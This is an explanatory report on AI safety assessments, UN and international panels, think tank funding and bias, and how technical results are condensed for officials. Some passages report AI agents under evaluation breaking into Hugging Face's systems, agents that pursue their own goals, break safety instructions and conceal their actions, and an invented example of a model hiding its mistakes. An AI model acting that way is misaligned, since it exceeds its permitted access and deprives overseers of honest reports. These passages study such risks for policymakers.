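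In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve a summary on reducing greenhouse gas emissions. The draft included figures showing how emissions had changed in countries grouped by income. Emissions had grown fast in upper-middle-income countries such as China. Some governments feared that these groupings would weaken their position in talks about who should cut emissions, and the figures were removed from the summary. The scientists kept the material in the full report, which far fewer officials read.

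Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had also removed about three-quarters of the summary's text on his subject. He suggested calling the document a summary *by* policymakers. The cuts did not make the science false, but an official who relied on the summary would have learned less about which countries' emissions were growing and how well climate agreements worked, both of which she needed to know to negotiate.

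In return, governments find it harder to dispute a sentence they have approved. A negotiator can quote the summary to a rival whose delegates approved it. This commitment has limits. In October 2018 governments approved a summary on global warming of 1.5°C, but two months later, at a climate conference in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait blocked a statement welcoming the report.

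Line-by-line approval would probably cause more problems for an AI assessment than for a climate assessment. Most of the leading models come from two rival countries, and either could object to a sentence about its own companies. Approval sessions also take time to prepare, and AI findings become outdated faster than most climate findings. Approval might be worthwhile if governments wanted to base a treaty on the text, because they would need facts they had all accepted. Bengio and his co-writers have more freedom to include awkward findings, but a minister can ignore their report without contradicting anything her government has signed.

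### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and European states voted in favour. The UN has 193 members, so about 70 did not take part in the vote.

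The panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Two are from the United States, despite its vote, and two are from China. Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes a mandate to produce yearly assessments that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", along with shorter briefs on particular subjects. The mandate excludes military AI, so the panel can't assess autonomous weapons.

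| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Governments and other organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau of scientists selects them | A chair leads the writers, and governments nominate reviewers | The General Assembly appoints 40 members |
| Governments' power over the text | They approve the summary line by line | They comment through the people they nominate | The members have full discretion over the content |
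| Usual pace | A set of major reports every five to seven years | A yearly edition, with updates in 2025 | A yearly report, with briefs in between |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the report was out in time for the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva that month, and the next annual report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027. The members broadly agreed on the text, but none had to endorse every point.

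Eight of the UN panel's 40 members come from African countries, whereas three of the 29 countries that nominated reviewers for the 2026 Safety Report are African. This difference probably affects what each group studies. The UN panel describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health minister in Addis Ababa may find that example more useful than a forecast of what American models will do in 2030. The wider membership also makes the panel more legitimate to countries that had no say in the Safety Report.

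The panel's tie to the UN is a weak spot in its independence. The UN's technology office coordinates the secretariat, and the preliminary report calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, developers and scientists. Readers should treat this suggestion as cautiously as they would an AI company's praise for self-regulation, though it may be good advice and the panel mentions other venues too. The panel is less dependent on a single government than the Safety Report is. Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation supported its first report, and the United States could not abolish it without persuading many of the states that voted for it.

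Some people work on both assessments. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. Panel members Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf have written for or advised the Safety Report, and the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat sat on the report's advisory panel in 2025. Because of this overlap, a claim that appears in both documents doesn't represent two independent opinions.

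The evidence dilemma is one such claim. The UN panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for it, but in its own summary the panel warns only that evidence may come too late. It omits the warning that early action can entrench bad measures. Officials who read only the UN version are therefore more likely to think the dilemma favours acting now.

### Can a yearly report keep up?

One objection to these assessments is that AI changes too fast for a yearly report. The 2025 Safety Report was finished on 5 December 2024, but before it came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. Bengio had to add a note saying that o3 had done much better than earlier models on difficult tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. On one test, it had scored at a level that he and many other experts had until recently thought was out of reach.

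The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, a rate equivalent to three- to eightfold growth per year. The 2026 Safety Report also reports rapid growth. AI agents could reliably complete some half-hour programming tasks, up from tasks of less than ten minutes a year earlier. Any such figure in an annual report will be badly out of date before the next edition.

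Bengio, Clare and Prunkl accept the objection in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, which announced shorter "Key Updates" between editions. The first came out on 15 October 2025, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025), and a second followed in November. These updates shorten the wait between a study and its appearance in the assessment, but not the wait for the study itself, which is often the larger part of the evidence dilemma.

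In 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI tried a faster kind of assessment, a brief on a single incident. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel released the brief on 21 September as an "advance unedited version". *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's announcement of the brief, gives two explanations for the incident. One is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The other, which the panel considers more serious, is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The first explanation would call for better security at AI companies, and the second for changes to training as well.

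The panel's brief separates what happened from what might happen later, and it does not predict a severe loss of control. Parts of the announcement are less careful, such as the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which a minister in a hurry is likely to remember. Quick publication also leaves other experts less time to find mistakes, so she should treat the brief as an early reading of the incident.

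An assessment's definitions and its list of unknowns can remain useful for years, after its numbers are out of date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which uses the term "AI systems" in line with the 2026 Safety Report. Shared terms make it easier for researchers and officials in different countries to compare what they are doing. The shared term is modest evidence of the Safety Report's influence, because one group of experts adopting another's vocabulary doesn't show that any government changed a decision.

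### Is the Safety Report too technical?

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, objected to the first edition within about a week of its publication. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that the report wrongly treats safety as a property of the model itself. The report's glossary defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Dobbe draws on *system safety*, a branch of engineering that studies how machines, people and organisations cause accidents together. On this view, a model is not safe or unsafe by itself, because whether it causes harm depends on who uses it, for what, and with what checks.

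Dobbe mainly criticizes the report for confusing safety with reliability. A very accurate facial recognition system can be dangerous if someone uses it to persecute a minority. An AI weather forecast can be wrong quite often without endangering a flight, because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes. Likewise, a model that hides its mistakes in 4 of 100 tests might be safe on a hospital ward where nurses check every note, but unsafe on one where nobody has time to.

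Dobbe also thinks the writers were vague about responsibility. They described malfunctions that cause harm even when users intend none. But once developers know about a type of malfunction, they can foresee the harm and often prevent it, while ordinary users can't. An official who accepts Dobbe's argument would ask what the developer and the hospital should have done, as well as what the model did.

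The objection is stronger against the 2025 edition's advice on reducing risks than against its account of them. The edition discusses malicious use, which covers Dobbe's facial recognition example. It also recommends attention to system safety, as he acknowledges, though the executive summary omits this. But the chapter on solutions is titled "Technical approaches to risk management", so officials learned more about adjusting models than about training staff or banning some uses.

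Dobbe goes further and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. For dangerous work, he would often prefer simpler systems with a specific purpose. This doesn't quite follow from his argument about context, because if checks by pilots can make an unreliable forecast safe, checks by nurses might do the same for a general-purpose model. Dobbe answers that such models are so flexible and hard to understand that nobody can be sure which checks they need. That is a good reason for caution on a hospital ward, but its strength depends on how well people can test the model and the checks together.

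Dobbe's criticism applies less to the 2026 edition. Its chapter has the broader title "Risk management" and includes sections on institutional challenges, organisational practices and societal resilience. Dobbe was one of the edition's informal reviewers, and Shalaleh Rismani, one of its core writers, had previously written a paper with him on finding hazards in AI systems. The broader chapter is consistent with the writers having taken his argument seriously, though they may have had other reasons for the changes. However, the edition's narrower scope leaves out bias and environmental harm, which are among the problems Dobbe thinks a technical view of safety neglects.

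The UN panel comes closer to Dobbe's position in its preliminary report, which calls for evaluations of the whole deployed system, "including model, tools, environment and users". In the announcement about Hugging Face, Bengio named three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Better security and supervision can change the environment, as Dobbe would recommend. But an agent that looks for ways around its supervisors poses a different problem from a weather forecast that is sometimes wrong, and designing checks for it requires the kind of technical research into models that Dobbe thinks has received too much of the attention.

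## What do think tanks bring, and do their agendas shape what officials hear?

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel describe risks without recommending policies, and AISI's founding paper stated that the institute would not determine regulation. Officials who read their work still have to choose what to do, and think tanks are usually willing to suggest options. Think tanks research and advise on public policy, normally from outside government. Most depend on donors and many hold strong views, so officials also have to judge how much of their advice reflects the evidence and how much reflects the preferences of donors or staff.

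### What think tanks produce

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) surveys several policy organizations that work on AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, publishes data-driven studies of AI and national security, on subjects such as export controls. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain studies the ethics of data and AI and asks the public what it thinks. The Nuffield Foundation started it with £5 million over five years. Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and other groups together to write guidance on good practice.

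CeSIA, a French think tank, concentrates on catastrophic risks. In the 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, CeSIA's head describes working with the European Union's AI Office on ways to test models for harmful manipulation. CeSIA also gives private briefings, and its head believes it was the first organization to brief three major international institutions on loss of human control over AI.

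These organizations can influence an official just by choosing what to study. If she asked all four about an AI system for hospitals, CSET might examine the country's dependence on foreign suppliers, and the Ada Lovelace Institute might ask whether patients had a say. The Partnership on AI might offer her a code of practice, and CeSIA might warn her about more powerful systems to come. Each could be right and still give her a different idea of the problem.

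Most think tank reports are far from the kind of document an official has to write. In 2026, the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting ran a competition for papers closer to that kind. The centre published forecasts on five AI questions, including autonomous weapons and the effect on jobs. Entrants submitted 29 papers, using a four-page template like the papers political leaders receive from their own staff, to set out options for a particular leader and recommend one.

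The competition's organizer argued that an official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. Before a proposal becomes law, outsiders also have to publicise the problem, officials monitor it, leaders tell them whether to pursue it, and officials write up the options and draft the legislation. The idea can lose its meaning or urgency at any of these handovers, and an outsider who supplies finished advice or a draft law skips most of them.

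This fits with British civil servants telling the Talbots that they preferred briefings, but the organizer's main evidence was personal experience. The judges' grades don't establish that any minister would act on the papers. The organizer also said that the influence of British think tanks often depends on how close they are to the governing party. If so, a better draft from a group without those ties may change little.

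A finished draft also gives its author more power than a report does. A short-staffed department might keep the think tank's definition of a dangerous model, its exemptions and its list of options, each of which involves a political choice. Officials would notice more of these choices if they asked every outside drafter which options it had rejected and why.

Think tanks also have to decide what to offer a government that isn't interested in their main concern. Whittlestone, who advises the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, addresses this problem in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. She recommends proposals that reduce AI risks and also serve another political goal, but she insists that the other benefit must be genuine. One of her examples is preparing for severe AI-enabled cyberattacks, which would also help a government notice early signs of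 more extreme threats. A minister who wants better cyber defences loses nothing if the plan's author is privately more worried about something else. But if the plan were a poor way to improve them, selling it on that basis would be close to the stealth advocacy that Pielke criticises.

### Borrowed authority

In *Murky Power*, the American sociologist Thomas Medvetz (2012) describes think tanks as boundary organizations that combine resources from academia, politics, business and the market, and so claim a mediating role. His book *Think Tanks in America* adds the media to that list. According to On Think Tanks' *Book Review*, he argues that think tanks both adopt and reject features of the fields around them. For example, they claim academic qualifications but reject the academic way of doing things.

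Suppose a think tank publishes a report on medical chatbots. The lead author's doctorate suggests that the findings are sound, and the presence of a former health minister on the think tank's board suggests that the proposal is practical. Funding from a technology company paid for the work and made the report look professional, and newspaper coverage of the launch makes it seem urgent. An official may be persuaded even if nobody outside the think tank has checked the findings.

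The different kinds of authority can also undermine each other. Gonzalez Hernando and Williams, drawing on Medvetz, note that heavy corporate backing can reduce a think tank's credibility among scholars, while people in other fields often dismiss a mostly academic one as politically ineffectual and slow. A think tank can therefore lose credibility while gaining salience, or the reverse, much like the AI institute that redesigned its test for hospital managers.

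Guston's boundary organizations are accountable to both science and politics, but a think tank can use the authority of science without being accountable to scientists. Medvetz made a similar point in an interview with Bruckner (2015), *The Think Tank Scholar*. He said that academics also face fashions and political pressure, but peer review and shared standards help them resist. Think tanks have a weaker filter and need money, media attention and the approval of political elites.

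Competition for attention can also affect established institutions. Columbia Journalism Review's *Received wisdom*, a review of Medvetz's book, recounts how newer, more publicity-minded American think tanks attracted large corporate donations, and how older ones then imitated them to survive. The Brookings Institution hired a full-time publicist, told its researchers to write opinion articles and invited journalists to weekly lunchtime lectures.

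Medvetz does see some value in think tanks. He told Bruckner that they can summarise complicated issues sensibly and put new ones on the political agenda. To do the latter, they have to raise subjects that officials don't yet want to discuss, which may lose them meetings in the short term. Whittlestone's advice helps a think tank keep those meetings, but if every AI think tank followed only the part about other goals, nobody would raise the unpopular subject. She also recommends arguing openly for AI safety.

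### Who pays

A few donors provide much of the money for AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a regularly updated list, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety donations in 2025 at $400 million across 226 grants. The table gives the bulletin's figures for four funders, including their expected donations for 2026.

| Funder | Donated in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
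| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Coefficient Giving provided about 82% of the four funders' total in 2025 and is expected to provide about 59% in 2026. These figures cover AI safety as a whole, including technical research, so they don't show how much went to think tanks. The bulletin also warns that it may count some donations twice when one funder passes money through another. Still, a safety think tank that loses Coefficient Giving's support has few donors of similar size to approach, and one of the largest new ones is connected to an AI developer.

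Coefficient Giving says that it is itself becoming less dependent on a single source of money, and that it changed its name to reflect its growing focus on working with several donors (*2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). Having more donors could make its budget more stable. But its own staff would presumably still assess applications, so the same people might still decide whether a think tank gets funded.

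According to Wallsten, CSET has received more than $100 million since 2019, mostly from Open Philanthropy, a concentration he calls extreme. He also lists safeguards: CSET publishes a list of its donors and sets its own research agenda, and Georgetown is responsible for it. He doesn't identify a CSET finding that the money changed, so his criticism concerns what could happen if the funder lost interest or disliked the work.

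Developers also pay for advice. Wallsten argues that the Partnership on AI produces consensus guidance rather than work that would make its funders uncomfortable, because any body that depends on the goodwill of the organizations it studies will tend to do so. He credits the Partnership with useful public goods, including a database of AI incidents, but gives no example of a study it avoided or softened. The Partnership has more than 126 partner organizations, and needing so many to agree could make its guidance cautious even if none of them paid for it.

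### What the record shows about influence

The evidence on access is better than the evidence on influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, counted 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, according to CeSIA's head. Industry had 84 of them, including ten with Google, while civil society had 12 and academics had one. Companies therefore had far more opportunities to persuade the Commission than think tanks and campaigners did, but the count doesn't show what anyone said or whether a law changed as a result.

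A count in the same essay makes it hard to believe that safety donors have captured the whole debate. CeSIA searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance and found "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Word counts are crude, because a submission can discuss loss of control without using any of these terms. But if donors worried about catastrophe controlled what civil society said, their concerns should have appeared more often.

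In an essay, CeSIA's head complains that safety groups play down their concerns, and claims that almost all the think tanks whose staff discuss existential risks freely in private obscure them in public. Around ten civil society organizations, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" on AI, once drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. The final text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because the drafters worried that officials who doubted a named risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own.

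This account comes from one participant, who runs a think tank that would benefit from more money for advocacy and tells readers to discount the essay for that reason. It is more believable because CeSIA's head admits doing the same thing. CeSIA removed the page on risks from its website to look more institutional, which its head now thinks was a mistake. If other groups behave similarly, an official who assumes that they exaggerate will discount a message they have already softened.

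There is less direct evidence that funders change what think tanks conclude. A funder can have an effect without editing any reports, by supporting people who already agree with it. The writers may then all be sincere while their reports, taken together, lean one way. CeSIA's head wonders why the Center for AI Policy, one of the few such groups in Washington, failed to get funding despite a strategy that looked sound. Without the funders' reasons, nobody can tell whether they disliked the center's views, doubted its competence or preferred to pay for research.

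Staff who share the same convictions can narrow an organization's advice even without pressure from donors. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared research on AI safety with research on AI ethics, which has dealt more with injustice and present harms. They used a language model to rate how far 3,536 papers engaged with the other field. It classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 59 papers as serious attempts to work on shared problems. The model may have misjudged some papers, and a specialised paper doesn't have to discuss a neighbouring field. But a think tank that recruits from only one of these fields will probably know much less about the other's concerns, whoever funds it.

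### A model of biased advice

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an adviser can convey to someone who knows that the adviser wants a different outcome. In their model, the adviser knows the truth, the decision-maker can't check what she hears, and the advice affects them both only through the decision she makes. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, restate the simplest version of this model, which is easy to apply to a think tank.

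Let θ be the danger from an AI product, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every value is equally likely, and only the think tank knows the true value. The official chooses how strict to make the rules, *y*, on the same scale. Her loss is (*y* − θ)², so she wants the strictness to match the danger, and large errors add much more to her loss than small ones. The think tank's loss is (*y* − θ − *b*)², so it wants rules that are stricter than she does by *b*, its bias.

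Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the danger is 0.3, so the think tank wants rules at 0.4. If the official believed every figure, the think tank would report a danger of 0.4. She knows this, so she would subtract 0.1 from whatever it reported. The think tank would then report 0.5, she would subtract more, and so on. Exact figures stop being informative, even though the two sides want almost the same thing.

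The think tank can still make a vaguer statement credible. Suppose it says only "low" or "high", and the two messages split the scale at a point *a*. An official who hears "low" knows that the danger is between 0 and *a*, and chooses the midpoint, *a*/2. If she hears "high", she chooses (1 + *a*)/2. The messages are believable only if the think tank has no reason to switch them. When the danger is exactly *a*, its preferred strictness, *a* + *b*, therefore has to lie halfway between her two choices:

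*a* + *b* = (2*a* + 1)/4, so *a* = 1/2 − 2*b*

When *b* is 0.1, the split is at 0.3 and the official chooses 0.15 or 0.65. At a danger of 0.3, the think tank wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. It prefers 0.15 at any lower danger and honestly says "low", and it prefers 0.65 at any higher danger and honestly says "high".

Her average squared error, the variance that remains after the advice, is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if she had no advice and always chose 0.5. A third believable message is impossible at this level of bias because each range has to be 4*b*, or 0.4, wider than the one below it. Even if the lowest range had almost no width, three ranges would need a scale 1.2 long, and this scale is only 1 long.

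| Bias *b* | Ranges the think tank can credibly report | What the official chooses | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 | 0.15 or 0.65 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 1 | 0.05 or 0.55 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | None | 0.50 | 0.083 |

In the table, reassurance from a think tank that favours strict rules is more precise than its warnings. At a bias of 0.1, "low" narrows the danger to less than a third of the scale, while "high" leaves more than two-thirds. An industry group that wants rules 0.1 looser splits the scale at 0.7, so its warnings are more precise than its reassurance. An official should pay particular attention when an adviser says something that goes against its usual position.

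The official's distrust also hurts the think tank. At a bias of 0.1, its average loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if she could be certain that it always told the exact truth. So even an adviser with an agenda has a reason to want a way to prove its honesty, although it would be tempted to exaggerate once she trusted it.

Think tanks fit the model imperfectly. The model covers a single conversation, but think tanks advise the same officials repeatedly and can lose their reputations. Their staff don't know the true danger either, and some may sincerely overestimate it by 0.1. An official who knew the size of that error could subtract it to get the true figure, because sincere staff would have no reason to inflate their next report in response. But she couldn't learn the size of the error from a list of donors.

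### Proof and rivals

An adviser that can prove its claims has much less room to mislead. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits Grossman and Milgrom with a separate line of theory, begun in 1981, in which advisers can withhold information but can't lie about it. Suppose a think tank has a verifiable test result of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and wants stricter rules than the official would set. If it stays silent, she might guess the average, 0.5. A think tank with 0.6 or 0.8 would therefore publish. Silence would then mean 0.2 or 0.4, so she would guess 0.3, and a think tank with 0.4 would publish too. Only a think tank with 0.2 would still stay silent, so she could infer its result.

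This works only if the official knows that the think tank has a result. If she thinks it may not have run the test, it can stay silent about a result of 0.2 and be mistaken for a think tank that has no result. A think tank might also run twenty tests and publish only the two most alarming results. Both would be true and anybody could check them, but they would mislead the official unless she knew about the other eighteen. Registering tests before running them would help.

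Evidence about a model is harder to check when outsiders can't examine the model. Independent testers and government institutes both depend on developers for access, so a think tank may be unable to repeat a company's test or prove that the company left something out.

An official who can't check a claim herself can ask a second adviser. Krishna and Morgan studied an official who consults two fully informed experts in turn. The second hears the first's advice, and the first knows this. When both are biased in the same direction, the official does at least as well by listening only to the less biased one. If that expert exaggerates the danger, the other will gladly support the exaggeration rather than correct it.

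When the experts lean in opposite directions, consulting both always helps unless both are extremists. An expert who wants loose rules has a reason to correct one who exaggerates the danger, and vice versa. But two extremists would give the same advice almost regardless of the facts, so the official learns nothing from their disagreement. The benefit also disappears if an extremist speaks last. In the version published two years later, *A model of expertise* (2001), the experts can reveal the whole truth if the official lets them rebut each other in an extended debate.

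Medvetz compared think tanks to expert witnesses in a trial, who cancel each other out until they are almost irrelevant. This resembles Krishna and Morgan's result for extremists, though it seems to contradict their result for opposing experts. An official learns little from hearing both a think tank that opposes every AI regulation and one that supports every one. She would learn more from two groups that have sometimes changed their minds or accepted an inconvenient finding.

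Like-minded advisers can be more useful than they are in this model, because real advisers know different things. One safety group may have tested an AI model's hacking skills while another interviewed hospital managers. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* also reaches a different result, using a model in which a second expert can help even if equally or more biased than the first, and the official prefers equal biases to opposite ones. She can also benefit by committing to an "element of surprise". Which advisers to combine therefore depends partly on how she makes the decision.

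The disagreement between these models bears on an essay in which CeSIA's head asks funders to stop treating repetition as waste. The essay argues that officials rarely change their minds after one conversation and are more likely to listen when several independent people raise the same problem. That may be true of persuasion, but if four think tanks share a donor and rely on the same three experiments, hearing from all four should make an official only a little more confident than hearing from one. She can check how much their evidence overlaps by asking each think tank what evidence it has that the others don't.

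### Four remedies

The easiest remedy is disclosure, in which a think tank publishes its donors, the size of their gifts and any conditions attached. Medvetz, in *The Double Opacity of Think Tanks*, welcomes this but considers it incomplete. He argues that professional policy experts build their careers by supplying politicians and journalists with useful arguments and quotable remarks, and that the need to serve these clients can make their work less rigorous even when donors apply no pressure. He also wants to know how politicians and journalists choose which experts to believe, which a list of donors can't show.

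The biased-advice model gives another reason to expect only modest gains from disclosure. The official in the model already knows the think tank's exact bias and still loses most of the detail. She could do better by accepting every report, because a precise figure with a small bias is more useful to her than a vague, unbiased one. If the think tank's bias were 0.1, her rules would nearly always be 0.1 too strict, but her average squared error would be about 0.009, compared with 0.031 when she is wary.

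That isn't a good argument for secrecy, because she can't know the bias is small unless somebody discloses it. If the bias were 0.5, the same trust would leave an error of about 0.167, twice the error from ignoring the think tank. Disclosure helps her decide whom to trust a little and whom to ignore. To recover the missing detail, she still needs evidence she can check or an opponent to challenge the think tank's claims.

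Wallsten warns that an organization with one funder has a single point of failure, and a second donor makes it easier to survive the loss of the first. But more donors make the advice more balanced only if their interests conflict, as those of the Health Effects Institute's sponsors did. Two foundations that both want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI would protect a think tank from a sudden budget cut but give it no new reason to question how large those risks are.

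If a safety foundation and an AI company both funded a think tank, the arrangement might be closer to the Health Effects Institute's. The foundation would object if the think tank ignored serious risks, and the company would object if it exaggerated them. But both funders might want to avoid some subjects, such as whether people who moved between them had influenced a policy.

Officials can consult rival advisers without changing how anyone raises money. Before deciding on a rule, an official could send a safety group's proposal to a critic for a written rebuttal, then let the group answer. The theory supports this most strongly when neither side is extreme and both know a lot about the subject. In AI, the side with more money can afford more experts, and a developer may have test results that its critic has never seen. The official would have to invite the poorer side deliberately and ask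 the developer to publish the results it relies on.

Wallsten proposes the most ambitious remedy, a research institute that donors cannot punish. Frontier AI companies and foundations would put $250 million into an irrevocable endowment. Donors would have no board seats or veto, and the board would appoint its own trustees at staggered times. The institute would be based away from political capitals, employ ten senior scholars and four postdoctoral researchers, and host 20 to 30 visitors a year. Its annual budget would be about $12 million, slightly less than 5% of the endowment.

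The institute would study how companies and governments behave, including whether published safety commitments constrain anyone. It wouldn't test models, so it wouldn't need the companies' permission to examine them. Wallsten is president of the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, but writes in a personal capacity. He compares his proposal to RAND, which developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence after 1948. He admits that RAND assumed people behaved more rationally than they do, which contributed to serious mistakes in Vietnam, and that it had great influence without democratic oversight.

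The financial part of Wallsten's proposal has some precedent. Meta put $280 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. But the board mostly reviews individual cases, so protecting an organization from its donor doesn't guarantee that it will work on important questions. Wallsten's institute would also be independent of any university, because Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute, an influential centre for research on AI governance, in 2024 even though, he says, it still had money.

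The proposal is weakest in its early years. A few companies and foundations would pay to start the institute, which would use its first two years of research to attract donors to the endowment. During those years it would have a strong reason to avoid offending the companies it studied. It would also choose its first scholars then, and Wallsten says they would define its identity for a decade or more. Donors could sign over the whole endowment before the institute hired anyone, but Wallsten wants the institute to demonstrate good work first, and donors probably do too.

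The companies might never provide the full amount. The founders of the Santa Fe Institute, an independent American research centre that Wallsten takes as a model, hoped for a $300 million endowment. Forty years later, it spends $9 million to $11 million a year and often runs a deficit. Wallsten's detailed budget for the proposed institute assumes no endowment income, and he suggests that even a $50 million endowment would cover only about a fifth of the costs. The institute would have to raise the rest from donors, members and grants, and some supporters could withdraw after an unwelcome report.

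An endowment also can't prevent like-minded staff from capturing an institute. If the first director hired fourteen people who shared a view of AI, they could keep producing the same kind of advice for years with no donor to object. Wallsten recommends drawing the first five scholars from at least three disciplines and having outsiders with no stake in the institute review its work. If the institute hasn't informed any policy, regulation or company decision after five years, he thinks its founders should redesign or close it.

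## What is gained and lost when a technical result is shortened for an official?

Even an adviser with no agenda has to leave things out. A paper on models that hide their mistakes may run to 40 pages, and the official who needs it may have 15 minutes. The adviser has to cut it to a page, and each cut can change what the official thinks the researchers found.

### What a short version gains

The most obvious gain is that the official reads the result. A good summary can also make research more useful by a standard officials themselves use. In *Truth Tests and Utility Tests*, Weiss and Bucuvalas (1980) asked decision-makers in American mental health services to rate real research reports, then looked for the qualities associated with high ratings. They concluded that officials test research for both truth and utility.

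In the *truth test*, officials asked whether they could trust a study. Their answers depended on the quality of the research and on whether the results agreed with what they already knew or expected. Quality counted for more when the results were surprising. In the *utility test*, officials asked whether the study gave them direction, either by pointing to something practical or by challenging the way things were done.

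A summary mostly helps with the utility test. Suppose the 40 pages include a finding that the model hid fewer mistakes when it expected somebody to check its work. An official drafting a rule for hospitals might never reach it. In a one-page summary the finding stands out, and it suggests requiring a nurse to review the model's notes.

Shortening a technical result weakens the official's truth test. A summariser tends to cut sample sizes and test conditions first, and without them the official can't judge the quality of the research, only whether the finding fits her expectations. She will then accept or dismiss an alarming page depending on whether she already fears AI, without weighing the research. Weiss and Bucuvalas did not test this, and they studied what officials said about social science, not what they did with it, but it follows fairly directly from their result.

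### Four things that drop out

A summary can omit a finding's scope, its uncertainty, the test conditions, and any disagreement among researchers. The table uses an invented version of the hospital example, in which a model hid a mistake in 4 of 100 runs of an office task.

| What drops out | In the paper | In the brief | What the official may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One model did this in one office task | "AI models hide their mistakes" | Every model does it on every ward |
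| Uncertainty | The true rate for this task is probably between 2 and 10 in 100 | "The rate is 4%" | A legal limit of 5% leaves a safe margin |
| Test conditions | The instructions warned the model that its manager disliked errors | Nothing | The model does this without any pressure |
| Disagreement | Some researchers think the model was confused and was not concealing anything | "Researchers found" | The question is settled |

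The range in the second row reflects sampling error. A model that hides its mistakes 8% of the time would quite often hide them in only 4 of 100 runs.

These losses can mislead the official in different directions. Leaving out the scope makes the problem look wider than the evidence supports. Leaving out the test conditions could make it look worse than it is, if the warning about the manager provoked the behaviour, or better, if the model recognised the test and behaved differently because of it. She therefore can't correct for a bad summary by discounting everything she reads by a fixed amount.

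### A warning to the prime minister

The four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November, sets out the growing risks from AI. De Zoete is the institute's director and Burnikell its director of research. One of their concerns was *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system builds a better one without human involvement, and that system builds the next.

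In their central sentence, the directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that, if AI stayed on its current course, its capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Self (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Burnham*, written for the website Politics.co.uk. The passage has four qualifications: the directors believe this rather than know it, they are highly uncertain, the claim depends on AI staying on its current course, and even then they say only that it could happen.

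Burnham kept all four when he spoke to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on 30 November. He read the sentence aloud and added that he did not wish to be alarmist, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But he also told the MPs, "We're at the tipping point", according to an AP report carried by the American station WSOC-TV.

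His press office was less careful with AISI's view. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) included a cautious line that "it looks like we could be approaching" a time when AI development involves few or no people. But it left out that AISI was highly uncertain about this, and it quoted Burnham as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The release went online at 15:14 and the letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) ten minutes later. In between, a journalist working from the government's website had only the version that omitted AISI's uncertainty.

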